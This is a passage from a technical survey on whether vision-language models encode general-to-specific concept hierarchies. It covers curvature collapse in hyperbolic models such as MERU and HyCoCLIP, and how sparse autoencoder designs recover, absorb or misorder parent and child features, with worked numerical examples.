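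The 100% violation rate in the other direction means that captions never lie inside the cones of their images. This should happen if captions are more general than images, but it would also happen if all captions had shorter vectors than all images for reasons unrelated to their content. Kim and colleagues therefore do not count it as evidence for or against a hierarchy.

### Why training opens the cones

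A caption at length 1 has a half-aperture of 11.5° when c = 1, 39.2° when c = 0.1, and 90° when c = 0.04. The model can therefore remove many violations by lowering c, without learning which captions are general.

Kim and colleagues tested whether training takes this shortcut by recording how strongly each part of the loss pushed on c in six training runs of MERU and HyCoCLIP. While c fell from 1 to 0.1, the entailment loss pushed it down at every step they measured. Even after being weighted by 0.2, the entailment loss typically pushed 10 to 140 times as strongly as the contrastive loss.

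The shortcut is not the only cause, since c still reached 0.1 in models trained without the entailment loss, though it took about 10,000 steps instead of 7,400. Early in these runs, u rose to about 1.6, well into the hyperbolic range, and then shrank. Fixing the entailment loss may therefore not be enough to keep a model hyperbolic.

Kim and colleagues made HyCoCLIP's loss stricter by lowering η from 1.2 to 0.7 for the relations between regions and images and between phrases and captions, but this did not help. In the medium-sized model, the share of images with fully open cones rose from 10.9% to 25.8%, and COCO retrieval fell by 3.4 points. ARGENT, a 2026 model by Huynh and colleagues, changes the loss so that a cone no longer widens when its vector shrinks. Huynh and colleagues report better results than HyCoCLIP's, but Kim and colleagues could not audit ARGENT because they did not have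 access to the model or its code.

### What order remains

Even if the cones fail, vector length could still separate general concepts from specific ones. Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes each belong to a broader class, by checking whether the specific class had the longer text vector. In the published models, this was no more common in correct pairs than in random ones. The largest difference was about 5 percentage points, and it favored the random pairs. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.5 points, so it could have missed a weaker order.

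Other tests did find slight signs of a hierarchy. In MERU, the vectors for general and specific concepts of the same branch differed slightly in length. In all three families, the caption of a whole image tended to have a longer vector than the phrase for one of its regions, and this tendency was stronger for correct pairs than for shuffled ones. CLIP's vectors before rescaling showed the opposite pattern. MERU was never trained on regions, so the pattern doesn't depend on training on that relation.

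The audit's criticisms mostly don't apply to the angles between concepts. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, the correlation between cosine distance and distance in WordNet was 0.37 for CLIP and between 0.46 and 0.49 for the published medium-sized hyperbolic models. The highest average, 0.51, came from a retrained HyCoCLIP whose curvature had fallen almost to zero. Adding the difference in vector length as a predictor explained at most 0.3% more of the variance. The hyperbolic models may thus have a somewhat clearer hierarchy than CLIP, but it is the angular kind that Hierarchical Angular Separation measures, which doesn't require hyperbolic space.

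Kim and colleagues also searched ImageNet for concepts at different depths of WordNet. Each query was the average embedding of the classes below the concept. For specific concepts, the medium-sized models all scored between 0.57 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. For general concepts, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP scored 0.33 to 0.34, while MERU and CLIP scored only 0.18 to 0.19. MERU is also hyperbolic but did about as poorly as CLIP, which suggests that the advantage comes from the boxes or from another part of how HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP are trained.

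### Reshaping a finished model

If angles encode most of the hierarchy, adjusting them directly may be simpler. Schwalbe and colleagues propose a method that does this after training, starting from a tree that the user wants the classes to follow. UMAP, an algorithm best known for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping neighbours together, turns this tree into target neighbourhoods. The method then learns a lightweight transformation that moves the embeddings towards these targets.

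This approach takes less compute than training MERU or HyCoCLIP, and it can use genuine is-a relations, whereas those two models learn from captions and boxes. It can also correct a specific grouping, such as the bird and deer that shared a parent in SigLIP's tree. However, it reduces zero-shot accuracy somewhat, since moving classes closer to their siblings can make them harder to tell apart.

The user supplies the tree, so a better fit after training or adjustment is not evidence that the original model had the hierarchy. A good fit on the chosen classes also doesn't guarantee that concepts outside the tree will be placed sensibly.

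The transformation also changes only the final embeddings, so it would not affect what LLaVA-1.5's language model receives from an earlier layer. Training with a new loss changes the encoder and could affect that layer, but the tests of MERU and HyCoCLIP described here covered only the final embeddings.

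## How do sparse autoencoders recover general and specific concepts?

To recover a concept hierarchy, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would need, for example, one feature for dogs and another for corgis, with both active on a photograph of a corgi. The usual training objective discourages this because it rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, and the SAE can often activate one fewer by leaving out the general feature. Some researchers therefore look for a hierarchy among the features of a trained SAE, while others change the SAE so that general and specific features have different roles.

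### Feature splitting

A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one may have separate features for corgis, labradors and poodles but none for dogs in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks that splits into features for full stops, commas and question marks. The general direction is still present, since the direction of each specific feature contains it, but a user who wants to strengthen "dog" has no single feature to adjust.

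Feature splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for words that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". Both features are easy to find, and together they identify the letter.

### Why sparsity silences the dog feature

In absorption, the general feature survives but is silent on some of its own examples. Let d_dog and d_corgi be directions of length 1 at right angles, where d_corgi carries only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A corgi photograph has the embedding d_dog + d_corgi, and a photograph of any other dog has the embedding d_dog. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

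| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of feature A | d_dog | d_dog |
| Direction of feature B | d_corgi | (d_dog + d_corgi)/√2 |
| Active on other dogs | A | A |
| Active on corgis | A and B | B |
| Active features, summed over 80 other dogs and 20 corgis | 120 | 100 |
| Activation, summed over the same photographs | 120 | 108.3 |

Absorption reduces the training penalty, whether that penalty is on the number of active features or their total activation. A TopK SAE always uses k features per image, but absorption frees one of them to represent something else in the picture, such as the beach. The encoder can easily keep feature A inactive on corgis. If feature A's encoder weights are d_dog − d_corgi, its score is 1 for other dogs and 1 − 1 = 0 for corgis.

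The embeddings in this example satisfy hierarchical orthogonality exactly, so an SAE can fail to recover a hierarchy that the model represents perfectly. A dog feature that does not activate on corgis is therefore not evidence against a hierarchy in the embeddings.

Chanin and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the SAE merged the parent's direction into the child's feature, and the parent's feature stayed inactive whenever the child was present. They found the same pattern in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on words that start with S, but not on "short", which had its own feature. Switching off the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the word's first letter, but only because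 part of that feature's direction represents "starts with S". They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. All of these SAEs were for language models.

Absorption can also be partial. If feature B has the direction 0.6 d_dog + 0.8 d_corgi and an activation of 1.25, it contributes 0.75 of d_dog and all of d_corgi. Feature A then needs an activation of only 0.25 on corgis, compared with 1 on other dogs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this soft absorption. In hard absorption, the parent feature, here A, does not activate on corgis at all. The paper reports both forms in SAEs trained on images.

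### Do larger dictionaries bring the parent back?

Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to prevent absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about size. They assume that each embedding is a sum of at most K directions from a large fixed set, and prove that an SAE with K active features recovers the most common directions first and rarer ones as its dictionary grows. A parent that disappears through splitting should therefore reappear alongside its children in a much larger dictionary.

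One study trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models and examined hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. SAEs of one of the two largest sizes recovered concepts best at every level of the hierarchies. In some cases, recovery of the parent concept got worse at medium sizes, then improved again at larger ones.

Different ways of enforcing sparsity may partly explain the disagreement. In the example above, a TopK SAE with room for both features reconstructs a corgi equally well with or without absorption, so silencing the dog feature does not lower its loss. A penalty on total activation favours absorption however large the dictionary is. Peng and colleagues did not test image embeddings, so it is unclear whether the same dictionary sizes would be enough for CLIP.

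### Reading a graph from co-activation

Even if a dictionary contains both dog and corgi, it is only a list. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, connect the features afterwards by measuring which ones are active together. For features u and v, they compute

C_uv = (sum of v's activations where u and v are both active) / (sum of all v's activations)

and make u a parent of v if C_uv reaches a threshold τ. The dog feature should be active whenever the corgi feature is, but not the other way round.

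In an invented example with 10,000 photographs and a threshold of 95%, the animal feature is active on 2,000 photographs and the daylight feature on 9,700. For simplicity, the example counts photographs without weighting them by activation.

| Possible parent u | Possible child v | v active | Both active | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | dog | 600 | 582 | 97% | link |
| dog | corgi | 100 | 96 | 96% | link |
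| corgi | dog | 600 | 96 | 16% | no link |
| grass | corgi | 100 | 70 | 70% | no link |
| daylight | corgi | 100 | 98 | 98% | link, removed by pruning |
| animal | corgi | 100 | 97 | 97% | link, removed as redundant |

Daylight passes the test only because it is active almost everywhere, which would make it a parent of nearly every feature. Grandien and colleagues, who build their graphs in a similar way, prune features with too many links and discard very small groups of features. They then apply transitive reduction, which deletes a direct link if a longer path already connects the same two features. For example, it deletes the direct link from animal to corgi because animal is already linked to dog, and dog to corgi.

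Weighting by activation reduces the effect of weak activations on the test. If the corgi feature has an activation of 1 on the 96 shared photographs and 0.25 on the other four, the weighted share is 96/97, or about 99%.

Hard absorption removes links from the graph. If the dog feature were active on only 10 of the 100 corgi photographs, that 10% share would fall below a high threshold, and corgi would become a child of animal with no link to dog. A graph built with a high threshold has little hard absorption among its links because the threshold excludes the pairs in which absorption occurred.

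A co-activation link isn't necessarily an is-a relation. Wittenmayer and colleagues compare features within small patches of an image, because cows and fields often appear in the same photograph but less often in the same patch. Their graph still places parts under wholes, such as a turtle's shell under the turtle. For CLIP, Grandien and colleagues use one embedding per image, which makes links between an object and its usual surroundings more likely.

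*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that false links also occur in language models. One feature, which had no recognisable meaning and was active on about 20% of words, counted as a parent of many others. Another represented times such as "today" and "morning" but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for political parties became its child. A parent's weak activations count in full because the weights in C_uv come only from the child.

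### Two kinds of Matryoshka SAE

Several designs instead try to build the order into training. Two are named Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls, but they nest different things.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the number of active features. Their SAE reconstructs each embedding several times from the same scores, keeping the highest k_1, then the highest k_2, and so on, with k doubling each time. The loss adds up the errors:

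L = Σ_i α_i ‖x − x̂_i‖², where x̂_i uses the k_i highest scores

The weights α_i are either all equal or larger for small k. After training, a user can choose any k or keep every feature with a positive score.

Bussmann and colleagues nest the dictionary. They fix an order of features and reconstruct the embedding from only the first m_1 of them, then from the first m_2, up to the whole dictionary:

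L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux, where x̂_m uses only the first m features

L_aux is a standard extra term that helps prevent features from staying inactive on every input. To show how the two objectives differ, the table gives the squared error for one corgi photograph, with the dog feature first in the dictionary.

| Reconstruction | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Nested sparsity, room for one active feature | 1 | 0 |
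| Nested sparsity, room for both | 0 | 0 |
| Nested dictionary, dog feature only | 1 | 2 |
| Nested dictionary, both features | 0 | 0 |

Absorption raises the loss with a nested dictionary, because the smallest reconstruction has no features to use when the dog feature is inactive. With nested sparsity, it lowers the loss, because one merged feature reconstructs more than either separate feature. However, this calculation leaves out much of the training. A single dog feature helps reconstruct many breeds, which matters when the dictionary is too small to give each breed its own feature, and the terms with large k let the dog feature stay active without a penalty.

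Nested sparsity guarantees only that the features selected for a small k are also selected for a larger k, which is true of any fixed ranking of scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the top features to be general, but a corgi feature can score highest on a corgi photograph.

In nested dictionaries, later features cannot contribute to the smaller reconstructions. This protects the dog feature from absorption only if a boundary falls between it and the corgi feature. If both are among the first m_1 features, the loss penalizes absorption no more than it would without nesting. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new boundaries at random for each batch, which spreads the protection across the dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the design also does not ensure that training finds the same features each time.

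### What the Matryoshka designs recover

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAE on CLIP embeddings of images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, and evaluated it on ImageNet. Each dictionary in the table has 6,144 features.

| SAE | Inactive features | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activation, weaker | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Penalty on activation, stronger | 64.9% | 0.4% |
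| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small k | 82.9% | 0.7% |

The Matryoshka SAE offers a good compromise between sparsity and accuracy. But it activates 17.1% of its 6,144 features, or about 1,050 per photograph, which is far more than a short path from general to specific would contain. The TopK figures are odd, since 5% of 6,144 is about 307 features rather than the intended 64. The evaluation may have kept every positive score. If so, the comparison does not show how TopK performs at its intended sparsity.

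As evidence of a hierarchy, the paper reports that reconstruction keeps improving as features are added in order of activation, whereas in TopK models it levels off soon after the number of features passes the k used in training. This shows that the strongest features carry the most information about an image, but strong features aren't necessarily general. An automatic naming procedure found valid names for only 140 features in the sparser version, which limits how much of the feature order anyone could check against a taxonomy.

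Bussmann and colleagues tested their design on artificial data and two language models, one of them Gemma-2-2B. On a small artificial tree of features, an ordinary SAE turned parent features off when their children were present, while the Matryoshka SAE kept them active. On Gemma, the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. Others have since applied nested dictionaries to images. Wittenmayer and colleagues use them for CLIP patches, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses them for the radiology model MAIRA-2.

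Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, found a side effect on an artificial tree with eleven parents, three of which had three children each. The nested dictionary kept parents and children apart, but it gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. The objective itself probably causes this. Suppose every dog is a corgi, a labrador or a poodle, equally often, and the three breeds' details e_1, e_2 and e_3 have length 1 and are at right angles. If only the dog feature is available, its best direction is the average dog:

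d_dog + (e_1 + e_2 + e_3)/3

The corgi feature then has to add e_1 − (e_1 + e_2 + e_3)/3, and the labrador and poodle features have the same form. Any two of these directions have a cosine of −0.5, so the three form an equilateral triangle around the average dog. They are still orthogonal to that average, so hierarchical orthogonality holds. But adding the corgi direction to an embedding would also reduce its labrador and poodle components.

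### Experts that run only with their parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, change the structure of the SAE and not just its loss. They start from Park and colleagues' idea that "corgi" is the vector for dog plus a difference vector. Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, has a top-level dictionary and a small separate SAE, called an expert, for each top-level feature. It processes an activation x in four steps:

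1. The top-level SAE scores its features and keeps the k highest.
2. For each of these features j, a matrix P_j projects x into a space with few dimensions.
3. The expert for j reconstructs the projection with a single one of its own features.
4. A second matrix U_j maps the result back, and the model adds everything up.

x̂ = Σ_j [ z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(P_j x) ], over the k selected features j

The main part of the loss is

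‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 ‖x − x̂_top‖²

where x̂_top uses the top-level features alone. Two smaller penalties discourage redundant top-level features and further activity. Because only k experts run for each input, the additional features cost little computation.

In this design, a child cannot be active without its parent, which rules out hard absorption between the two. Each child has exactly one parent, and the tree always has two levels. The architecture doesn't ensure that the parent represents "dog" or that its children represent breeds. The top-level feature could simply act as a switch for a group of unrelated expert features, and the second error term, with its weight of 0.1, is a weak safeguard against that. Soft absorption also remains possible, since an expert's output may include part of the dog direction.

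Muchane and colleagues tested H-SAE only on a language model, Gemma 2-2B, where it reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE. One top-level feature for marriage had child features for divorce and engagement. When Grandien and colleagues trained an H-SAE on CLIP, the child features were rarely more specific than their parents.

### Explaining what remains

Costa and colleagues' own design, MP-SAE, replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, a simpler relative of orthogonal matching pursuit. Instead of scoring all features at once, it subtracts each selected feature's contribution from the remainder r before it picks the next. With feature directions of length 1, each step is

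j = the feature with the largest d_j · r

z_j ← z_j + d_j · r

r ← r − (d_j · r) d_j

For a photograph of a corgi, MP-SAE's first step might account for "dog", leaving only the details specific to corgis. MP-SAE learns its dictionary and has no tree, whereas Nguyen, Ding and Vidal's method is given a dictionary and a tree in advance.

Each step leaves a remainder at right angles to the feature just selected, and the reconstruction error never grows. However, the remainder may not stay at right angles to features selected earlier. For example, with feature directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding (3, 1), the first step selects (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1). The second selects (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which is no longer at right angles to (1, 0). Costa and colleagues report that in practice the remainder is often nearly at right angles to all the selected features.

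Matching pursuit also may not select the general concept first. If the dictionary contains a merged direction (d_dog + d_corgi)/√2, its dot product with a corgi embedding is 1.41, compared with 1 for d_dog. Matching pursuit then selects the merged feature, which leaves no remainder, so the dog feature does not activate. On the artificial tree, however, training did find separate directions for parents and children. MP-SAE was the only design tested that recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, except when siblings were very similar.

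On real images, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at comparable sparsity for CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a standard vision transformer. It may also help with the modality gap, because many of its features responded to both images and captions, unlike those of ordinary SAEs. Costa and colleagues suggest that the first steps remove information specific to images or text, so later steps can find what the two share. They caution that the method suits concepts that build on one another and may suit flat categories less well.

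### The graphs these designs produce on CLIP

Grandien and colleagues trained all these designs on CLIP's image embeddings and built co-activation graphs for the designs that have no built-in tree. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| SAE | Features in the graph | Links | Levels in the deepest branch | Features at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
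| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The H-SAE figures follow entirely from its architecture, which has 361 parents with 16 children each. MP-SAE has no graph because the method relies on similar features activating together, which rarely happens with matching pursuit. The MP-SAE dictionary may still contain general and specific directions that this method cannot detect.

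The nested-dictionary design has a smaller graph than an ordinary TopK SAE, although its loss penalises absorption. Nested sparsity has by far the deepest graph. These results are the opposite of what the corgi calculation suggests, possibly because any two features have more chances to coincide when many are active. A deep graph is therefore not necessarily a good hierarchy, and Grandien and colleagues score the quality of the links separately.

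### Is a tree the right shape?

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE combines nested dictionaries with H-SAE's rule that a child needs an active parent, and allows more than two levels. If f_i is the ordinary activation of a feature and a(i) is its parent, the new activation is

f*_i(x) = f_i(x) if f*_a(i)(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Features at the top level have no such condition. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first level alone, the first two levels together, and so on.

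The method also revises the tree during training by moving features that have been inactive for a long time to parents that need more children. It judges this need by the reconstruction error that accumulates while a parent is active. If two parents have accumulated errors of 90 and 30 and there are four children to distribute, the first gets three and the second gets one, so that the error per child is 30 for both.

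The rule guarantees that a child feature is never active without its parent. To check whether the two are also related in meaning, Cao and colleagues train a linear probe for the child's concept and require both features' directions to align with it. The feature for times fails this test as a parent of the feature for political parties. They prove that their loss encourages such alignment, but they tested the design only on language models.

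Tree SAE still gives each feature a single parent, although dog has two in WordNet. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allow a feature to have no parent, one or several. Their adaptive graph SAE alternates between choosing parents for the current features and retraining the features to fit the graph. It judges a whole set of parents P at once. All the parents must usually be active when the child c is, the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve, and the parents' combined contribution must resemble the child's:

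S(c, P) = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ_p z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²

The averages cover inputs on which the child is active, and S must exceed a threshold.

This last condition conflicts with the cleanest solution to the corgi problem. If the corgi feature holds only d_corgi, at right angles to d_dog, and both activations are 1, then S = 1 − 2 = −1, and the method rejects dog as a parent. The method can identify a parent only if the child's direction repeats some of the parent's content.

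Absorption realignment then moves the parent's content from the child feature back to the parent. In the earlier example of soft absorption, the corgi feature had the direction 0.6 d_dog + 0.8 d_corgi and an activation of 1.25, while the dog feature had an activation of 0.25. Realignment leaves only d_corgi in the corgi feature, with an activation of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and raises the dog feature's activation to 0.25 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 1. The reconstruction stays the same. Hard absorption is more difficult to repair because the dog feature is inactive on corgis, and realignment requires a parent to be active with its child. On Gemma-2-2B, one round of realignment reduced a standard measure of absorption from 42.1% to 28.1%.

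Shen and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial graph of 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The method recovered the correct set of parents for all 24 features, while Tree SAE did so for eight. Tree SAE allows each feature only one parent, so it could have recovered at most 16 sets, but it also found only two of the eight single parents.

On Gemma-2-2B, 23.6% of the features with a parent had more than one. For example, a feature for appellants in lawsuits had three parents: one for appeals to a higher court, one for the word "appeal" and related words, and one for the parties to a case. All three were active on 442 of the child's 484 occurrences. A picture of a corgi puppy could similarly belong under both "corgi" and "puppy", but Shen and colleagues did not test image models. Nearly 65% of the roughly 30,700 features in their graph had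 neither a parent nor a child.

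## Are the hierarchies found by sparse autoencoders sound?

Many SAE features for images fit into a sensible order from general to specific, but most of the resulting graphs have only about two levels, and general features often weaken when specific ones are strongly active. Grandien and colleagues found this by defining the conditions a feature hierarchy should satisfy and testing six SAE designs against them. Two other studies from 2026 raise doubts about the features themselves, which may cover only fragments of an object or change when the SAE is retrained.

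### What a hierarchy of features should satisfy

Grandien and colleagues use tennis as an example of a parent and tennis racket as one of its children. People need a racket to play tennis, but a racket is not a kind of tennis, so the relation is broader than is-a. Their requirements concern three levels:

- **Single concepts.** People should be able to recognise what each feature represents.
- **Graph structure.** A child should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should be related to each other.
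- **Co-activation.** Whenever the racket feature is active, the tennis feature should be active too, and on average at least as strongly. An active tennis feature should often come with an active child, and the activations of tennis and its children should rise and fall together.

For single concepts, they use the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are:

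s_m(f) = Σ_ij ã_i ã_j cos(e_i, e_j) / Σ_ij ã_i ã_j

Here e_i is the embedding of image i and ã_i is the feature's activation on it, rescaled between 0 and 1. A feature for rackets should score higher than a feature for tennis, which also covers courts and players.

The first score for graph structure, hierarchical abstractness, relies on this difference between parent p and child c:

s_ha(p, c) = 1 if s_m(p) < s_m(c), and 0 otherwise

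Sibling similarity compares the children of one parent. If ē_c is the average embedding of the 20 images that activate child c most, weighted by activation, then

s_ss(p) = average of cos(ē_c, ē_c') over all pairs of children of p

Four scores cover co-activation. Activation implication is the share of images with an active child on which the parent is also active, so it detects hard absorption:

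s_ai(p, c) = P(a_p > 0 | a_c > 0)

Activation dominance is the share of images on which the parent is at least as active as the child, when both are active:

s_ad(p, c) = P(a_p ≥ a_c | a_p > 0 and a_c > 0)

Refinement frequency is the share of images with an active parent on which at least one child is active:

s_rf(p) = P(some child of p is active | a_p > 0)

Conditional correlation is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child, over images with at least one active child:

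s_cc(p) = Spearman correlation of a_p and max_c a_c

An invented example with a single child shows why one score is not enough.

| Photograph | Tennis feature | Racket feature |
|---|---|---|
| Stadium during a match | 5 | 1 |
| Player at the baseline | 4 | 2 |
| Player hitting a ball | 3 | 3 |
| Racket leaning on a net | 1 | 4 |
| Racket in close-up | 0.5 | 5 |
| Empty court | 2 | 0 |

The tennis feature is active on all five photographs where the racket feature is active, so activation implication is 1 and there is no hard absorption. Activation dominance is 3/5 and refinement frequency is 5/6. But there is soft absorption, because the tennis feature weakens steadily as the racket feature grows stronger, giving a conditional correlation of −1. A search for tennis photographs that ranked them by the tennis feature would put the racket close-up last, below the empty court.

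### How far the monosemanticity score can be trusted

The formula above, which divides by the sum of the weights, is from the published version of Pach and colleagues' paper. The first version divided by the number of image pairs, so a feature active on 100 of 50,000 images could not score above about 0.000004, although the paper reported scores close to 1.

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement by showing people two sets of images and asking which was more focused on a single concept. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 such questions from a pool of 71 people. The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 100% when the two features' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 56.6%, little better than guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1. Hierarchical abstractness ignores the size of the difference, so a link can pass because of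 a difference that people would barely notice.

The scores also depend on the encoder used to measure similarity. When Pach and colleagues used a CLIP encoder, the original neurons of a CLIP model scored about 0.48 on average. When they used DINOv2 instead, a vision model that learns from images without text, the best of these neurons scored 0.01. A CLIP-based score of 0.5 may therefore mean only that two random photographs have fairly similar CLIP embeddings. Grandien and colleagues account for this by comparing their scores with the average similarity of random images.

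### Six designs and three encoders

Grandien and colleagues tested TopK, the two Matryoshka designs, H-SAE, MP-SAE and EWG-SAE. EWG-SAE divides its features into groups and penalises activity in some groups more than others. They trained each design on activations from three models: CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a multimodal language model from Google. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used one embedding per image, with 500,000 images to build the graphs and another 500,000 to evaluate them. Gemma-4 has 280 patch vectors per image, so they used fewer images, 50,000 to build the graphs and 70,000 to evaluate them.

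The researchers built the co-activation graphs with a threshold of 0.9, which largely guarantees a high activation implication score. The other scores are more informative because the researchers did not use them to select the links.

Each design's graph was built and evaluated using only the 64 highest activations per input. Having more features active at once therefore cannot explain the deep graph from nested sparsity, which trains with up to 6,144 active features.

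### Mostly two levels

The table shows how many features each design has at each level of its CLIP graph, averaged over three training runs. MP-SAE produced no graph.

| SAE | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 161 | 1,880 | 79 | 1 |
| EWG-SAE | 139 | 833 | 3 | 0 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 84 | 926 | 2 | 0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 371 | 1,823 | 949 | 198 |
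| H-SAE | 361 | 5,776 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than 4% of the features in the TopK graph lie below the second level, compared with about a third for nested sparsity. The deepest branch with nested sparsity averages 5.67 levels for CLIP, 6.33 for DINOv2 and 4.67 for Gemma-4, more than with any other design.

However, many of these features may be near-duplicates. Grandien and colleagues measured the overlap of two siblings as the number of images on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is active. With nested sparsity on CLIP, about 1,700 features, roughly half the graph, have an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. The average overlap with the closest sibling is 0.065 at the first level and between 0.46 and 0.49 at every level below it.

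The monosemanticity scores suggest the same, since they rise clearly from the first level to the second but hardly change after that. A graph with five or six levels therefore has only one clear step from general to specific, followed by groups of similar features that often occur together.

Ordinary TopK does surprisingly well on graph structure. Its graph covers about a third of its features and scores high on hierarchical abstractness and sibling similarity. EWG-SAE does no better than TopK and often slightly worse. Nested dictionaries improve co-activation, but their features are so broad that parents and children hardly differ in monosemanticity, and hierarchical abstractness is close to chance. Nested sparsity has the best overall balance, and its parents are often active together with at least one child.

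### When children look more general than their parents

H-SAE satisfies the rules of a hierarchy without representing one. Its activation implication and refinement frequency are high by design, but its hierarchical abstractness is close to 0, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so nearly every child has a lower monosemanticity score than its parent.

In one H-SAE example, a fairly coherent parent responds to kitchens and living rooms, while the images that most activate one of its children have nothing recognisable in common. The child scores low because it is incoherent, not because it represents a more general concept such as buildings. A low score for a child therefore does not mean that H-SAE learned the hierarchy upside down.

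The abstractness score doesn't distinguish these two cases. It can also make a bad hierarchy look good, because a parent active on unrelated photographs would count as more general than any coherent child. Grandien and colleagues remove parents linked to more than 5% of all features, which excludes the worst cases, but a noisy parent with twenty children would remain.

They also checked the score on ImageNet's own hierarchy by treating each category as a feature that is active on its members. The child was more monosemantic than its parent in 94% of links. The score therefore works for real categories, but every ImageNet category is coherent, so this check doesn't show how the score handles noise.

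### Soft absorption in every design

All the designs with a graph show soft absorption. In each, many parents' activation falls as their children's rises, although the average conditional correlation is above zero. Matryoshka training does not prevent this, and in H-SAE the strengths of parent and child remain poorly correlated. Grandien and colleagues found no clear relation between absorption and depth under nested sparsity.

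Activation dominance is weaker evidence of absorption than conditional correlation, because SAE features have no common scale. Suppose an embedding is d_tennis + 2 d_racket, where the two directions are orthogonal and have length 1. An SAE that recovers both directions perfectly gives the tennis feature an activation of 1 and the racket feature an activation of 2. The parent feature, tennis, is then weaker than its child, racket, even though no absorption has occurred.

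Normalisation can also cause a negative correlation. If all embeddings have the same length, a stronger racket component limits how large the other components can be. In a vector of length 1 with a racket component of 0.6, a tennis component at right angles to it can be at most 0.8. If the racket component rises to 0.8, the limit for tennis falls to 0.6. Comparing SAE activations with the output of a linear probe for tennis on the same embeddings would help distinguish the causes. If the probe's output stays constant while the SAE's tennis feature weakens, the SAE is responsible.

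The scores are most useful in combination, because a graph with almost no hierarchy can still do very well on one requirement. When Grandien and colleagues linked features by the similarity of their activation patterns instead, they did get a graph for MP-SAE. Its parents were at least as active as their children in 94% of the cases where both were active. But parents were active in only 12% of the cases where a child was, and hierarchical abstractness was 0.03.

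The researchers suggest that the pressure for sparsity may need rethinking, since a less sparse SAE with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure. They also suggest fixing the upper levels of a hierarchy during training and letting the SAE discover the lower ones.

### Swimming pools and billiards

In a nested-sparsity graph for CLIP, Grandien and colleagues label one parent "pool". Its children respond to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiard tables look different and have different uses, but English captions use "pool" for both swimming and billiards, and training on these captions can move their image embeddings closer together. DINOv2 learns without text, so a shared word could not create such a parent in a DINOv2 graph.

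The SAE may have recovered this part of CLIP's embeddings accurately. A feature that responds to both pools of water and billiard tables is a mistake only if we expect the graph to follow a taxonomy of things. This overlap would matter for steering, because someone who strengthens "pool" to add water to a scene might get a billiard table.

The scores are unlikely to reveal a problem with this branch because they are computed from the embeddings of the encoder under study. If CLIP places swimming pools near billiard tables, their CLIP-based sibling similarity will be high. Measuring similarity with a second encoder, such as DINOv2 for an SAE trained on CLIP, would make the test more independent.

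Other branches are more conventional. A feature for birds has children for several types of bird, including chickens, and the chicken feature has children for roosters, hens and eggs. But an egg is not a kind of chicken, and the bird feature also has a child for angels, probably because of their wings. In a less successful branch, the parent responds mostly to birds against an open sky, and its children include features for pictures of the moon and for plants.

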